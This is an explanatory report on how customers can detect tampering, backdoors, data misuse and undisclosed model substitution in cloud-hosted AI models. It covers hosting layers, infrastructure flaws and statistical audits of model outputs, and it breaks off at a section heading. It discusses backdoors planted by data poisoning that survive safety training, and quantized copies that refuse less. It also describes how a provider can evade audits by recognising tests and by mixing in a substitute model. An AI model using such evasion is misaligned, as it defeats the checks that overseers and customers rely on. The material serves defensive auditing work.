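# Detecting tampering, backdoors and data misuse in AI models hosted in the cloud

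## How a hosted model runs and who controls each layer

Most people who use a large AI model use it on somebody else's computers. Running one takes costly chips, a great deal of memory and specialist engineers, and few organisations have all three. Most therefore buy access over the internet, which *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) calls Model-as-a-Service. The provider is whoever runs the machines or the model service. The customer rents the machines or sends requests to the model, and relies on the provider for whatever the customer cannot see.

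That reliance creates a security problem because someone may alter the model, plant hidden behaviour in it, or misuse the data customers send. A customer's chances of finding out depend on which parts of the system the customer controls, and the system has more parts than a simple exchange of question and answer suggests.

### From the customer's program to the answer

Suppose a company's program asks a hosted model to summarise a contract. The program sends the text over an encrypted connection to a gateway. The gateway checks the caller's account, enforces usage limits and content rules, and counts tokens (the word fragments that models take in and put out) for the bill. Zhou and colleagues point out that the gateway is the customer's only means of observing what the provider served and what it charged for.

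The serving software sits behind the gateway. It schedules requests and feeds them to the model. *LLMs in Cloud* (Noor, Rafee and colleagues, 2026) describes two phases. During prefill, the model processes all the tokens in the prompt in parallel. During decoding, it produces the answer one token at a time, and each new token requires another pass through all of the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. The serving software saves intermediate results in a key-value cache to avoid repeating work. The cache for a long conversation can take up tens of gigabytes. The software also runs requests from different customers, or tenants, on the same chips, so the contract in the example may be held in memory alongside other customers' text.

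The serving software runs on lower layers, which support it rather than being later steps in handling the request. A fault or change in any of these layers can affect everything above it.

The layer nearest the model is usually a container, a package that holds a program and the libraries it needs. *NIST Guidance on Application Container Security* (Chandramouli, Souppaya and Scarfone, 2017), a bulletin from the US standards agency NIST, describes how containers are created. Developers build an image, which is the package before it runs, and store it in a registry. A tool called an orchestrator then copies the image to a machine and starts it. To make changes, operators normally destroy the running container and start a new one from an updated image instead of editing it. This keeps copies consistent, but a bad image in the registry can reach every machine that uses it.

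Containers share the core of one operating system, and in the cloud that operating system often runs inside a virtual machine, a software imitation of a whole computer. The hypervisor divides one physical machine among several virtual machines and controls them all. The firmware, one layer below, is the built-in software that starts the hardware and manages it at the lowest level. In *The Security Design of the AWS Nitro System* (2024), Amazon's cloud company, AWS, describes its version of these layers: a deliberately small hypervisor, separate cards that handle input and output, and a security chip that protects the firmware from unauthorised changes.

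The bottom layer is the accelerator, a chip such as a GPU or TPU that does most of the arithmetic. The weights have to be in or near its memory before the model can answer, and Noor and colleagues put the delay at tens of seconds to minutes when a service starts from nothing. After the accelerator computes the summary's tokens, the serving software sends them back through the gateway to the company's program.

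### Four ways of hosting

A customer that rents machines gets the most control. It installs its own operating system and serving software and loads its own weights, while the provider controls the hypervisor and the hardware. However, AWS also offers "bare metal" machines, on which customers can use their own hypervisor or none.

With a managed endpoint, the customer supplies the model weights, often from a model it has trained further on its own data, and the provider runs them. This is closest to platform as a service. According to Microsoft's *Describe the shared responsibility model*, the provider of such a service is responsible for the operating system and runtime environment, and the customer is responsible for its application code, configuration, access controls and data.

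A customer using a provider's model API (application programming interface) controls little more than its own requests and account settings, because the provider also supplies the model. The provider's role may be split between two companies. Amazon Bedrock, an AWS service, offers models from other firms. According to AWS's *Data protection* page, AWS copies each model company's software into accounts that only AWS operates, and the model company cannot see the logs, prompts or answers. A customer using one of these models therefore trusts the model company to make the weights and AWS to handle them afterwards.

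Finally, a customer may go through an intermediary (a reseller, router or gateway) that passes requests on. Developers use routers to manage access keys, reduce cost and switch models when one fails, as *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026) explains.

The table shows who normally controls each layer.

| Layer | Rented machines | Managed endpoint with customer's weights | Provider's model API | Through an intermediary |
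|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | Customer | Provider | Provider | Intermediary, then provider |
| Weights | Customer | Customer supplies them; provider stores and loads them | Provider | Provider; intermediary can choose the model |
| Serving software | Customer | Provider | Provider | Provider |
| Container | Customer | Provider | Provider | Provider |
| Virtual machine and its operating system | Customer | Provider | Provider | Provider |
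| Hypervisor | Provider, except on bare metal | Provider | Provider | Provider |
| Firmware | Provider | Provider | Provider | Provider |
| Accelerator | Provider owns it; customer's software uses it | Provider | Provider | Provider |

The last column is accurate only if the intermediary forwards the request to the provider it names. Zhou and colleagues note that the customer cannot verify this without an additional mechanism. Security duties also don't always match control. Microsoft and the industry coalition CoSAI (2026) publish schemes that divide security tasks between the parties, and a customer can be responsible for securing a layer that it can barely see.

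### Weights, hashes and signatures

A large model has tens to hundreds of billions of weights, which are numbers set during training. They are stored in large files, alongside smaller configuration files. Anyone who can rewrite these files can change what the model does. A person is unlikely to spot the change by looking through billions of numbers, but two old cryptographic tools can help.

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length, called a hash. The *hash function* entry in NIST's glossary compares the hash to a fingerprint of the file. The hash depends on the whole file, so changing a single weight will in practice change it. With a sound function, nobody can feasibly find two different files that share a hash, or find a file that produces a given hash. Comparing hashes shows only whether the files differ, so a harmless format conversion and a malicious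 rewrite both produce a mismatch.

A hash check also needs a trustworthy reference hash, because an intruder who can replace the weights may also be able to replace the hash published next to them. The publisher can guard against this by signing the hash with a private key, so that anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. According to NIST's *digital signature* entry, a signature establishes where the data came from, that nobody has altered it, and that the signer cannot later disown it.

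*An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes how publishers can sign models. The publisher lists every file in the model, records a hash for each, and signs the list. A valid signature shows that the expected publisher released exactly these files. It is not evidence that the model is safe, because a publisher can unknowingly sign a flawed model. Checking the signature requires the model's files, which customers of a model API don't have.

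### Tampering, backdoors and data misuse

Tampering is an unauthorised change to a model, its serving software or its settings. An intruder who gets into a provider's storage and overwrites the weights with a retrained version has tampered with the model. Whether a change is authorised depends on who had the right to decide on it. The customer has that right for weights it uploaded, and the provider has it for its own model, within the limits of what it has promised.

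A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when an input contains a trigger known to whoever planted it. For example, a coding model might write sound programs unless the prompt contains a certain project name, in which case it inserts a security hole. An attacker can plant a backdoor without touching the hosted system. Zhou and colleagues review studies in which researchers planted triggers by poisoning training data, and one study that found that deliberately trained backdoors survive standard safety training.

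Data misuse means reading, keeping, sharing or training on customer data in ways the parties did not agree to. For example, a provider misuses data if it promises to delete prompts but trains its next model on them, even if the model that answered those prompts has no backdoor and has not been tampered with.

Tampering, backdoors and data misuse can overlap. An intruder may tamper with a model to install a backdoor, which may then leak data. But the three leave different traces. If a supplier planted the backdoor before anyone signed the files, every hash will match. If an employee copies prompts from a log, neither the weights nor the answers change.

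### A compressed model that refuses less

A case is harder to classify when nobody intends any harm. Suppose a provider serves a model with 16 bits per weight and, without telling anyone, replaces it with a copy whose weights are rounded to 4 bits. This rounding, called quantization, shrinks the model to about a quarter of its size, so it costs less to run. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) treats the swap as the cheat that matters for cost when the underlying weights stay the same. The 4-bit copy scores about as well on the provider's usual quality tests, but it answers some dangerous requests that the original refused.

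In *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, Kadadekar (2026) tested six models in different numerical formats, for a total of 51 combinations. In nine of them, quality held steady or improved while the refusal rate fell by 12 to 68 percentage points. The largest drop was in a compressed one-billion-parameter Llama model whose score on one quality measure rose by more than eight points, so a provider that checked only quality could have approved it.

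Compression does not consistently make models less safe. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, compared three small chat models with their 4-bit copies and found shifts in opposite directions. The compressed copy of a Llama model complied with 34.8% of a set of jailbreak prompts (prompts written to get around a model's refusals), down from 45.0% for the original. A compressed Qwen model continued harmful replies more often when the experimenter supplied the first few words, and the third model showed no significant change. The effect also depended on the rounding method. One common 4-bit format shifted neither the Llama nor the Qwen model, and it changed refusals by less than three points in Kadadekar's tests. Both authors used models of about seven billion parameters or fewer, and neither examined a commercial hosted service, so it is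 still unknown how often such shifts occur in the much larger models that providers sell.

Serving a model through an API other than the one advertised, including a compressed or retrained version, is best called model substitution. It involves no trigger and no misuse of data, so it is neither a backdoor nor data misuse. It is not clearly tampering either, because the provider may be entitled to change its own model. Making the same change to a customer's weights on a managed endpoint without permission would be tampering. *Ventor-QTest* (2026) ranks provider behaviour by how adversarial it is, and places undisclosed quantization just above honest numerical differences and well below forging the model's name or giving auditors a better model than everyone else gets.

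Zhou and colleagues offer a more exact test. Let M(x) be the range of answers, with their probabilities, that the contracted model would give to a request x, and let S(x) be the same for the service as it actually runs. The service keeps its promise if

D(S(x), M(x)) ≤ ε for every request x in the workload,

where D is an agreed measure of distance and ε is a tolerance for harmless differences between chips or batches of requests. (A further condition requires the bill to match the tokens consumed.) Compression that pushes the distance past ε breaks the promise, whatever the motive. The difficulty is in the word "workload". If it contains only contract summaries, a model that has changed only in its response to dangerous requests will pass.

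In a worse variant of this case, which Kaya cites from work by Egashira and colleagues, an attacker prepares weights that behave well at full precision and badly after quantization. This resembles a backdoor, except that the trigger is quantization rather than something in the input. The provider would unknowingly activate the bad behavior by quantizing the model, but whoever supplied the weights would be responsible.

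### Who could be responsible

The provider is the most obvious suspect in a substitution, because it controls the serving software and saves money from the swap. An employee could also make the substitution against company policy. How much an employee can access depends on the system's design. A post on AWS's compute blog states that typical commercial hypervisors give administrators full access, whereas operators of AWS's own hypervisor get only a restricted interface that cannot reach customer data. Saidi, in *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine*, adds that AWS has mathematically proved isolation properties for the part that separates virtual machines. The proof covers the core operations that start, run and shut down a virtual machine, and it assumes that the hardware and the compiler work correctly. These are a company's claims about its own product, although Saidi says that outside firms such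 as NCC Group have validated the wider design. The protections also apply to staff who operate the infrastructure beneath the virtual machine, and do little to restrain an engineer who runs a model company's serving software inside it.

An outside intruder who steals a password, for example, may gain the same powers as an employee, and the customer would see no difference. Another tenant usually has much less access, but it shares hardware and sometimes caches. The system responds faster to a prompt it has already cached, so a stranger can guess at someone else's text and check the guess by timing the reply. Zhou and colleagues report that an audit of 17 commercial API providers in late 2024 detected caching at eight, seven of which shared the cache between users.

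Suppliers of weights and software are involved before the service starts. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) observes that the team that trains a model is generally not the team that deploys it. The provider can be a victim here as much as the customer. One scan that Zhou and colleagues cite found 91 malicious models on Hugging Face, a large public model library, that ran code when someone loaded them.

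A router between the customer and the provider handles requests and answers as plain text if it ends the customer's encrypted connection. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) describes how a malicious router can steal secrets, rewrite the commands that a model sends to other software, or attack only when a chosen trigger appears. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* cites researchers who found malicious routers in actual use. To the customer, an attack that waits for a trigger would look just like a backdoor in the model, even if the provider were running the exact weights that their publisher had signed.

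## What customers can and cannot observe

A customer who suspects that a hosted model has changed can examine only its answers, how long they took to arrive, the bill, and any logs or statements the provider supplies. The customer cannot tell whether a claim about the provider's system is true if this evidence could be the same either way.

Opacity takes two forms. An *unobserved fact* is one the customer has no evidence about, such as the numerical format of a model's weights when the provider never mentions it. An *unverifiable report* is a statement by the provider that the customer cannot check. For example, a service may put a model's name in every response, but a response from a different model could carry the same name. Asking providers to publish more mostly turns unobserved facts into unverifiable reports, which is some progress because a company takes a risk when it makes a false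 statement.

How much a provider discloses does not determine how much customers can verify. A provider can keep its weights secret and still let customers confirm that they haven't changed since last month, if trustworthy hardware signs a hash of the weights. Even long technical documents may give customers no way to tell whether they describe the machines that handle their requests.

Most services choose each token by a weighted random draw, so the same weights can give two different answers to the same question. This randomness is separate from opacity, since an engineer with full access to the machine would also see the answers vary. But it makes opacity harder to overcome, because the customer has to compare distributions of answers instead of looking for a single wrong one.

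### Checking a hypervisor from inside a virtual machine

A customer who rents a virtual machine controls its operating system and can install any checking tool, but none can reliably check the hypervisor. A tool that tries to read the hypervisor's code from memory can only use addresses that the hypervisor has assigned to the virtual machine, and the hypervisor controls which part of physical memory each address maps to. It can therefore leave out its own code or return a clean copy. The disk, clock and network card are also unreliable sources, because the hypervisor can emulate them all.

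In *SubVirt*, King, Chen and colleagues (2006) explain that lower layers of a system control upper ones because they "implement the abstractions upon which upper layers depend". They demonstrated this by installing their own hypervisor beneath existing Windows XP and Linux systems. Malicious software running at that level could record keystrokes and network traffic, and could copy text just before a program encrypted it. Security tools in the original operating system had no access to this activity. One of the four malicious programs they built also defeated a detector of the time that looked for virtual machines.

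The attacker described by King and colleagues needed administrator rights and a restart to get underneath the victim's system. A cloud customer's virtual machine already runs on someone else's hypervisor, so a malicious provider, or an intruder with the provider's powers, needs neither. The customer knows that a hypervisor is there, but needs to find out whether it is the one the provider describes. King and colleagues note that a virtual machine resembles a real one more closely the more completely the hypervisor virtualises it, so a careless attacker may leave traces. A failed check therefore deserves investigation, though passing one is only weak evidence that nothing is wrong.

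Spies have used this advantage in practice. *VMware ESXi Zero-Day Used by Chinese Espionage Actor* (Marvi, Slaybaugh and colleagues, 2023) describes intrusions that the security firm Mandiant investigated at several organisations. The attackers took over machines running VMware's hypervisor, then used a previously unknown flaw to run commands and move files inside the virtual machines it hosted, without needing their passwords. By default, the virtual machines did not log this activity. The attackers also removed log entries and backdated their own software so that it appeared to be part of the legitimate installation.

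With default settings, the owner of an affected virtual machine could not have noticed the commands, although Marvi and colleagues mention optional logging that would have recorded them. Mandiant recovered the attackers' scripts because it could investigate the hypervisor machines and the servers that managed them, which a cloud customer cannot do.

A proper check needs a route that doesn't pass through the hypervisor. *A Survey of Security Research for Operating Systems* (2026) describes HyperSentry, a research system that examines a hypervisor over a separate channel the hypervisor cannot detect. In a cloud, the provider would normally own that channel too, so the customer would just get another report from the provider. The main proposal for letting the customer check such a report is signed evidence from hardware.

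### Containers on a shared machine

Some AI services run different customers' containers on the same machine, with only the containers separating them. In 2025 the security firm Wiz found a flaw in the NVIDIA Container Toolkit, which connects containers to NVIDIA's GPUs. According to Wiz's *NVIDIAScape*, a malicious container could use the flaw to gain full control of the host machine, then read, steal or alter the data and models of every other customer on it. The flaw scored 9.0 out of 10 for severity. It affected versions up to 1.17.7, though the older ones only in one mode of operation, and version 1.17.8 fixed it.

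Wiz reported the flaw on 17 May 2025, but customers had no public notice of it until NVIDIA published its bulletin 59 days later, on 15 July. Customers who ran their own hosts could then check their version and upgrade, while customers of managed services had to rely on the provider to do both.

Noticing an actual attack would have been much harder. As with hypervisors, an intruder who controls the host controls the layer beneath every container, and the victim's own tools depend on that layer. The US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded no exploitation as of 18 July 2025, in an entry in MITRE's *CVE-2025-23266*. That is only mildly reassuring, because this kind of attack leaves victims little to report.

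### Memory on the accelerator

GPUs were first built for graphics, where speed mattered and leaks seldom did any harm. Trail of Bits' *LeftoverLocals* (2024) describes how this history has left them hard for outsiders to examine. Makers of ordinary processors publish volumes of documentation about their chips' instructions, whereas NVIDIA provides a few short tables. Much of the software between a model and the chip is closed, although AMD's ROCm software is open to outside inspection. Few tools exist for analysing compiled GPU programs, and Trail of Bits, a security firm, knew of no common specification for how a GPU should handle sensitive data. Even with a complete copy of an open model, a customer may be unable to find out what the chip does with their prompts.

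The LeftoverLocals flaw, which Trail of Bits reported in September 2023 and made public on 16 January 2024, involved a small, fast area of memory that GPU programs use for temporary data. Some GPUs didn't clear this memory between programs, so another user of the same GPU could read what was left. In a demonstration on an AMD Radeon RX 7900 XT, about 181 megabytes leaked for each query to a model of seven billion parameters, which was enough for the researchers to reconstruct the model's answer almost word for word.

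The researchers tested 11 devices from seven makers and found the leak on products from AMD, Apple and Qualcomm. Google later confirmed it on some Imagination GPUs. CERT/CC, the vulnerability centre that coordinated the disclosure, noted that tests had not found it on NVIDIA devices, which many AI services use. The demonstration was also partly artificial, because the researchers replaced one of the model software's routines with their own version, which stored data in a more typical way.

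An affected user would almost certainly not have noticed the theft. The GPU neither checked nor logged such reads, and Trail of Bits found that constant eavesdropping caused almost no visible slowdown. Users could in principle rewrite their GPU programs to wipe the memory after use, but the relevant code is often deep inside libraries, and a compiler may remove the wipe because it appears to do nothing.

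Trail of Bits discovered the flaw and knew precisely what to look for but, like any customer, could not establish whether commercial clouds were exposed. It thought many were probably safe, because cloud companies tend to give each customer a whole GPU or to divide one physically. However, it had no conclusive evidence, which it blamed on a "general lack of visibility" into how these systems work.

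The repair was also hard to observe. AMD's *GPU Memory Leaks* lists fixes that began in May 2024. The firmware update that protects virtual machines from one another on the MI210, a data-centre accelerator, is dated 9 June 2025, nearly 17 months after the disclosure. AMD's remedy is a new operating mode that clears memory between programs and stops them from running in parallel. The mode is off until an administrator turns it on, and AMD expects it to reduce performance. Where the provider administers the hardware, the provider has to accept the slower performance, and a customer would have trouble telling whether the mode was on.

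### Tests of 25 AI clouds

Researchers found these incidents while studying one product at a time. Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt (2026) looked at whole services in *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security*. They work with SemiAnalysis, a research firm that rates "neoclouds", newer cloud companies that specialise in renting out GPUs. Between April and July 2026, the firm tested 32 clusters from 25 neoclouds, using an ordinary tenant's access. The testers looked only for flaws that were already public, some of which had been public for more than three years.

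The testers could still see information about other tenants on some clusters, and on others they broke out of containers or virtual machines. In the worst case, a provider ran several tenants on the same machines with software more than two years out of date, which the testers used to run their own code in a second tenant's environment. They also owned that environment, so they harmed nobody. vCluster's *For AI Clouds, Hard Tenant Isolation Is Not Optional. SemiAnalysis Agrees* (2026) responds on behalf of the company whose software the provider had used, and attributes the problem to a configuration that went against the company's documentation.

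One of the other tenants on that system was a well-known company selling access to open models through OpenRouter, a popular intermediary. An attacker there could have read users' prompts and possibly changed the answers. If those answers went to a coding agent that runs commands automatically, the attacker could have run commands on the user's computer. The response and the service would have looked normal to the user, who might not have known that the neocloud was involved.

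At another provider, each tenant had a monitoring dashboard that showed only its own machines. But the access key behind the dashboard could fetch the logs and measurements of every tenant, including banks, telecoms companies and a national intelligence agency. The exposed data included GPU usage, project names and the number of requests their models received. On a third system, a misconfigured internal network revealed 532 host names and other endpoints, some belonging to other customers.

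The testers also used the 2025 flaw in the NVIDIA Container Toolkit to escape from containers at multiple providers, a year after the fix came out. They gained control of the virtual machine around the container but did not try to break out of the virtual machine.

A less familiar risk comes from network cards that contain a small computer with its own operating system, which the provider uses to enforce the boundaries between tenants. Anything a malicious tenant changes on the card survives when the provider wipes the host machine for the next tenant. Nanos and colleagues found at least one host that left a path to the card open. A tenant can test for that path, but properly securing the card also prevents the tenant from checking whether a previous tenant altered it.

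Affected customers had few means of noticing any of this. A tenant can check whether it can see other tenants, and SemiAnalysis publishes a free tool that looks for outdated software from the customer's side. A customer running such tests may find a weakness but cannot tell whether another tenant has used it. The bank whose measurements were exposed would have found nothing unusual on its own dashboard. SemiAnalysis reported its findings to the providers and says every provider either confirmed a fix in writing or let the testers verify it within 90 days. Where a provider was slow or hostile, the firm went to that provider's customers and investors.

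The article describes individual cases and doesn't count how many of the 25 providers had each fault, so it is better evidence of what can go wrong than of how often it does. SemiAnalysis also sells research on this industry. But the providers knew the firm would test the clusters they supplied, so they had good reason to set them up properly.

### What a managed service returns

Customers of a managed service can't run tests like these on the machine because they only have access to the interface. According to Zhou and colleagues, the interface gives them tokens, response times and, on some services, log-probabilities, which show how likely each token was under the model. Customers also receive the provider's claims about which model ran and how many tokens it used.

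| What the customer receives | What it leaves open |
|---|---|
| Text of the answer | Which weights produced it, and whether anyone changed it on the way |
| Log-probabilities, where the service offers them | Whether the numbers come from the named model |
| Response time | Whether a delay came from heavy traffic, different hardware or a different model |
| Name of the model | Whether the name is true |
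| Token count and bill | Whether the count is right, especially for tokens the service generates but does not show |
| Activity logs | Anything the provider did not record or chose to leave out |

Customers also normally cannot tell from the interface which version of the serving software is running, which staff can read stored prompts, or whose requests shared the chip. Unusual response times can be a sign of a shared cache, but this is an unintended effect of the design, and the provider does not report it.

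Answers and log-probabilities are weak evidence of which model ran, but they are stronger evidence than the model's name. They depend on the model that ran, so substituting another model may leave a statistical trace in them. The provider attaches the name as a label, so seeing it on many responses gives a customer no more evidence than seeing it once.

Researchers have paid little attention to the customer's side of model hosting. Zhou and colleagues classified 120 studies of hosted models, and only 13.3% dealt with accountability, the service's availability and cost, or whether it delivers what was promised. They also compared seven groups of standards and regulations and found that none covers the integrity of the service from the customer's point of view.

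### How far secrecy is justified

Providers have good reasons for hiding some of this. The strongest is the privacy of other tenants, and the shared monitoring key shows what happens when a provider neglects it. But privacy justifies withholding only information about others. It does not justify refusing to tell customers which version of the container toolkit runs beneath their own workloads, or whether the memory-clearing mode is on.

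Security is a stronger reason to withhold information from customers. Nanos and colleagues themselves advise providers to keep tenants away from management networks and from the computers inside network cards. Disclosing a flaw early can also help attackers, so NVIDIA gives participating cloud companies advance notice to prepare fixes before the flaw becomes public. But this argument applies only until a fix is out. After that, an attacker can rent a machine and test for the flaw, so a provider that hides its software versions may be keeping them mainly from honest customers.

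Providers can reasonably withhold weights and serving code as trade secrets, because both are expensive to produce. Even sharing log-probabilities carries some risk, since researchers have used model interfaces to steal parts of proprietary models. It is harder to justify withholding a hash of the weights, which would let customers see that a model had changed without revealing its contents. A provider might not want competitors to know how often it updates its models, but this matters much less than protecting the weights, and must be weighed against customers' interest in knowing what they are paying for.

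Providers sometimes also object to disclosure because it could hurt their reputation. SemiAnalysis reported that, in a November 2025 test, it could see other endpoints on one provider's network. The provider's marketing team twice asked SemiAnalysis to remove or reword the sentence, arguing that it could harm the brand and that engineers had since fixed the problem. SemiAnalysis kept the finding.

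Large customers can negotiate away some of these limits. According to Nanos and colleagues, leading AI companies rent whole machines without the provider's software on them, and generally give the provider's staff read-only access. A small company buying tokens through an API lacks the leverage to negotiate such terms.

### Two clouds with the same evidence

Customers may be unable to tell from the answers, response times, bills and logs they receive whether the cloud hosting a model has been compromised. An intruder who controls the hypervisor could copy every prompt while all four remain the same as in a cloud that works as the provider describes.

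Let H stand for the honest cloud, C for the compromised one and E for the customer's evidence. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives

P(H | E) / P(C | E) = [P(E | H) / P(E | C)] × [P(H) / P(C)].

The fraction in square brackets on the left compares how likely the evidence is in each cloud. Here the two likelihoods are equal, so the fraction is 1 and the customer's odds don't change. Better statistical analysis or another year of logs couldn't change them either. The customer needs evidence that is more likely in one cloud than in the other and that the intruder cannot forge.

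Sending the model more requests would help a customer detect a backdoor, because a backdoored model would answer some request the customer hasn't yet tried differently from an untampered one. No request can reveal an intruder who only copies prompts, because copying them doesn't change the model's answers.

Records from the hypervisor's machine might reveal an intrusion, as they did for Mandiant, but an intruder who controls that machine can edit them. Sending each record immediately to a separate company would protect the records already sent, but not later ones, because the intruder can change what the machine sends. An inspector could examine the machine directly, preferably without warning, because the group that Mandiant investigated replaced traces of its work less than a week after they were publicly identified. Even then, a clean result would apply only to that machine on the day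 of the inspection.

Two other kinds of evidence do not depend on the intruder's honesty in the same way. A chip could sign a record of the software it loaded, using a key that the hypervisor cannot reach. The customer could also plant distinctive text in its prompts and watch for it to appear somewhere it shouldn't. This works only if the intruder uses the copied prompts in a way the customer can see.

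A customer can plant text without the provider's help, but it cannot make the provider's hardware sign anything. Zhou and colleagues examined 50 defences and found that customers cannot, on their own, adopt any of the cryptographic or hardware protections against the provider, so an honest provider has to build the means of proving its honesty. If it hasn't, the customer can't conclude much, because an honest provider may not have paid for the work.

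## Detecting a substituted or altered model from its outputs

Customers can collect a model's answers without the provider's help, and a few hundred answers often cost less than a dollar. Because the answers vary at random, an auditor compares a sample from the service with a sample from the promised model and tests whether both could have come from the same distribution.

The definition of service integrity by Zhou and colleagues sets the standard, with its tolerance ε for the distance between served and promised answers. The comparison covers everything the model generates, including the reasoning tokens that some services bill for but never show. The definition's condition for the bill is

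c(S, x) = π(τ(x)),

where τ(x) is the number of tokens the service really used, π is the published pricing and c(S, x) is the charge. Comparing visible answers cannot test this condition. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) looks for substitution in the summaries of hidden reasoning that some services display, but the customer still never sees the tokens on the bill.

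Practical tests don't fully match the definition. An auditor can't try every request, so a test measures an average over some set of prompts. Many tests also check whether the two distributions are exactly equal, which sets ε to zero. Honest providers running the same weights on different chips don't produce exactly equal distributions, so a sensitive enough test will flag them too.

### Model equality testing

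*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) treats the question as a standard statistical problem, deciding whether two samples come from the same source.

1. The auditor chooses prompts. In the main experiments these were 25 snippets of Wikipedia in five languages, and the model had to continue each one for up to 50 tokens.
2. The auditor collects about ten answers per prompt from the service, and as many from a reference, such as the published weights running on the auditor's own machine with the same sampling settings.
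3. A function called a kernel scores how similar two answers to the same prompt are. The kernel that worked best counts the positions at which both answers have the same token.
4. The auditor combines these scores into the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which is the average similarity between two reference answers, plus the average similarity between two answers from the service, minus twice the average similarity between one of each.
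5. To find out whether the result could be luck, the auditor pools all the answers, deals them at random into two new piles and computes the MMD again, many times over. If the real value is larger than 95% of the shuffled ones, the auditor concludes that the distributions differ.

An example with one-word answers shows why the MMD measures distance. Suppose the reference model says "yes" 70% of the time, the service says "yes" 50% of the time, and both otherwise say "no". Two answers from the reference model match with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58. Two answers from the service match with probability 0.50, and an answer from the reference model matches one from the service with probability 0.50. The MMD is 0.58 + 0.50 − 2 × 0.50 = 0.08, and it would be zero if both said "yes" equally often. For longer answers, the token-matching kernel can miss differences, so an MMD of zero doesn't prove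 that two models are the same.

Gao and colleagues tried the test on models they had compressed or watermarked (a watermark is a slight bias in word choice that lets a provider recognise its own text). With ten answers per prompt, the test's median power, or probability of detecting a real difference, was 77.4%. It was worst at telling 32-bit weights from 16-bit ones, a change few customers would mind.

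The test also detected a Llama model that the researchers had trained a little further on computer code, even though the test prompts came from Wikipedia. After a single pass through the training data, it detected the change more than half the time. This helps an auditor who doesn't know what an intruder changed, because retraining on one subject can leave traces in others. An intruder trying to hide the change might leave fewer traces.

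### Audits of commercial services

In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints that nine providers ran for four of Meta's Llama models. Eleven endpoints gave answers with a different distribution from those of Meta's published weights. The researchers flagged an endpoint only if it differed from both the 32-bit and the 16-bit version, so that a provider would not fail for using an ordinary format.

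Every endpoint from Perplexity failed. On the Wikipedia prompts, its version of one Llama model was about as far from the original as GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different company's model. Azure, Deepinfra and Together.ai passed all their tests. Liang co-founded Together.ai, a conflict of interest the paper discloses. The researchers shared nothing with any provider before publication.

The audit could not establish why the 11 endpoints differed. Only two of the nine providers had disclosed any optimisation that would alter the distribution, and one of them, Together.ai, mentioned quantization and still passed. A different distribution was not always worse. On a set of programming problems, the MMD between two services accounted for only about 39% of the variation in the gap between their accuracy scores.

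Later audits using other tests also found deviations. Zhu, Ye and colleagues, whose method is discussed below under evasion, flagged a small Llama model at both providers where they tested it, Nebius and Novita, but cleared a Gemma model at Nebius. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) compared pairs of providers selling the same model and flagged 14 of the 15 pairs. It attributes the differences to quantization and to variations in the low-level programs that run on the chips. It also cites a survey of "shadow APIs", which resell access to well-known models, where about 45.8% of endpoints failed an identity check. One endpoint sold as GPT-5 matched the fingerprint of GLM-4-9B, a model from another developer.

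These results vary a lot in seriousness. A provider that sells one company's model under another's name is either cheating its customers or has a serious fault in its system. But if nearly every pair of providers differs measurably, such a difference is poor grounds for an accusation. The auditor needs to know how large the difference is and what ordinary engineering could have caused it.

### Compression, mixing and recognised tests

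A dishonest provider can make a substitution harder to detect. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) examined several ways of doing this in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* The simplest is to substitute a compressed copy of the same model. Programs trained to tell models apart by their writing can often distinguish model families, but their accuracy on compressed copies was close to the 50% expected from guessing. Asking the model for its name doesn't help either, since a compressed copy gives the same reply as the original.

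A provider may also recognise a test and send it to the genuine model. Public benchmarks are easy to recognise because their questions are published. The provider can then send all other requests to the cheaper model and keep its high benchmark scores.

Where a service offers log-probabilities, they would be more detailed evidence than text. But Cai and colleagues found that they vary even when the weights are unchanged, because different hardware and serving software round numbers differently. An auditor who expects an exact match will raise false alarms, but allowing for this variation may let a subtle substitution go undetected. Because of these weaknesses, Cai and colleagues turn to hardware attestation.

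Mixing is the evasion that is easiest to analyse. Let q be the share of requests that go to the substitute, P the distribution of the promised model's answers and R that of the substitute's. The customer then receives answers from

Q = (1 − q)P + qR.

The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same set of answers. If a substitute model R answers a fraction q of requests and the real model P answers the rest, the distance between the resulting mixture Q and P is q times the distance between R and P. For example, if the distance between the substitute and the real model is 0.2 and the substitute answers 5% of requests, the distance between the mixture and the real model is only 0.01.

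Suppose an auditor looks at the set of answers on which the two models disagree most, and the real model gives an answer in that set 50% of the time and the substitute 70%. If the provider substitutes 5% of requests, the mixture gives such an answer 51% of the time. With n answers, the standard error of the measured share is about 0.5/√n, so the auditor needs 10,000 answers to reduce it to half a percentage point and make the one-point gap two standard errors wide. Even then, the auditor would catch the substitution only about half the time at the usual 5% false alarm rate. Catching it 80% of the time would take nearly 20,000 answers. If the provider substituted every request, the gap would be 20 points, and 25 answers would work as well as 10,000 do for the one-point gap.

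So in this example the number of answers needed grows with 1/q², and halving the substituted share quadruples that number. But the number doesn't depend on the total variation distance alone. Suppose instead that 20% of the substitute's answers are ones the real model would never give. The distance is again 0.2, but if the substitute handles 5% of requests, these answers make up 1% of the total, and an auditor would have a 95% chance of seeing at least one within 300 requests.

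*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* bases its test, IRIS, on this kind of answer. IRIS asks for short random strings, such as a series of coin flips, because language models are bad at producing them and their errors differ from model to model. When single answers reveal the substitute often enough, the number of requests needed to detect it grows roughly with 1/q, where q is the share of requests the substitute answers. At q = 0.3, IRIS detected the mixture 85% of the time on average, with false alarms in 1.7% of cases. These figures exclude pairs of models that the method could not separate well enough. IRIS can also estimate q to within about 0.04 if it already has samples from the substitute.

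### The rank-based uniformity test

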